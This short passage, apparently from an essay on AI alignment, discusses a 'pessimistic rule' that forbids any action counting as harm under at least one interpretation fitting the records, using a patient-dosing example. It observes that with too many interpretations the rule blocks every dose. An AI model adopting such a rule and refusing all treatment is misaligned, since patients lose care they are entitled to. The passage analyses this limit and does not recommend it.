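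It is hard to know in advance which cases those are. Where the candidates differ in ways that nobody has thought to test, the engineers can use the pessimistic rule and forbid every action that counts as harm under at least one reading that fits the records. This protects patient b only if one of those readings counts slow, unnoticed damage as harm. If too many readings fit, the rule will forbid every dose, because each will count as harm under at least one of them.
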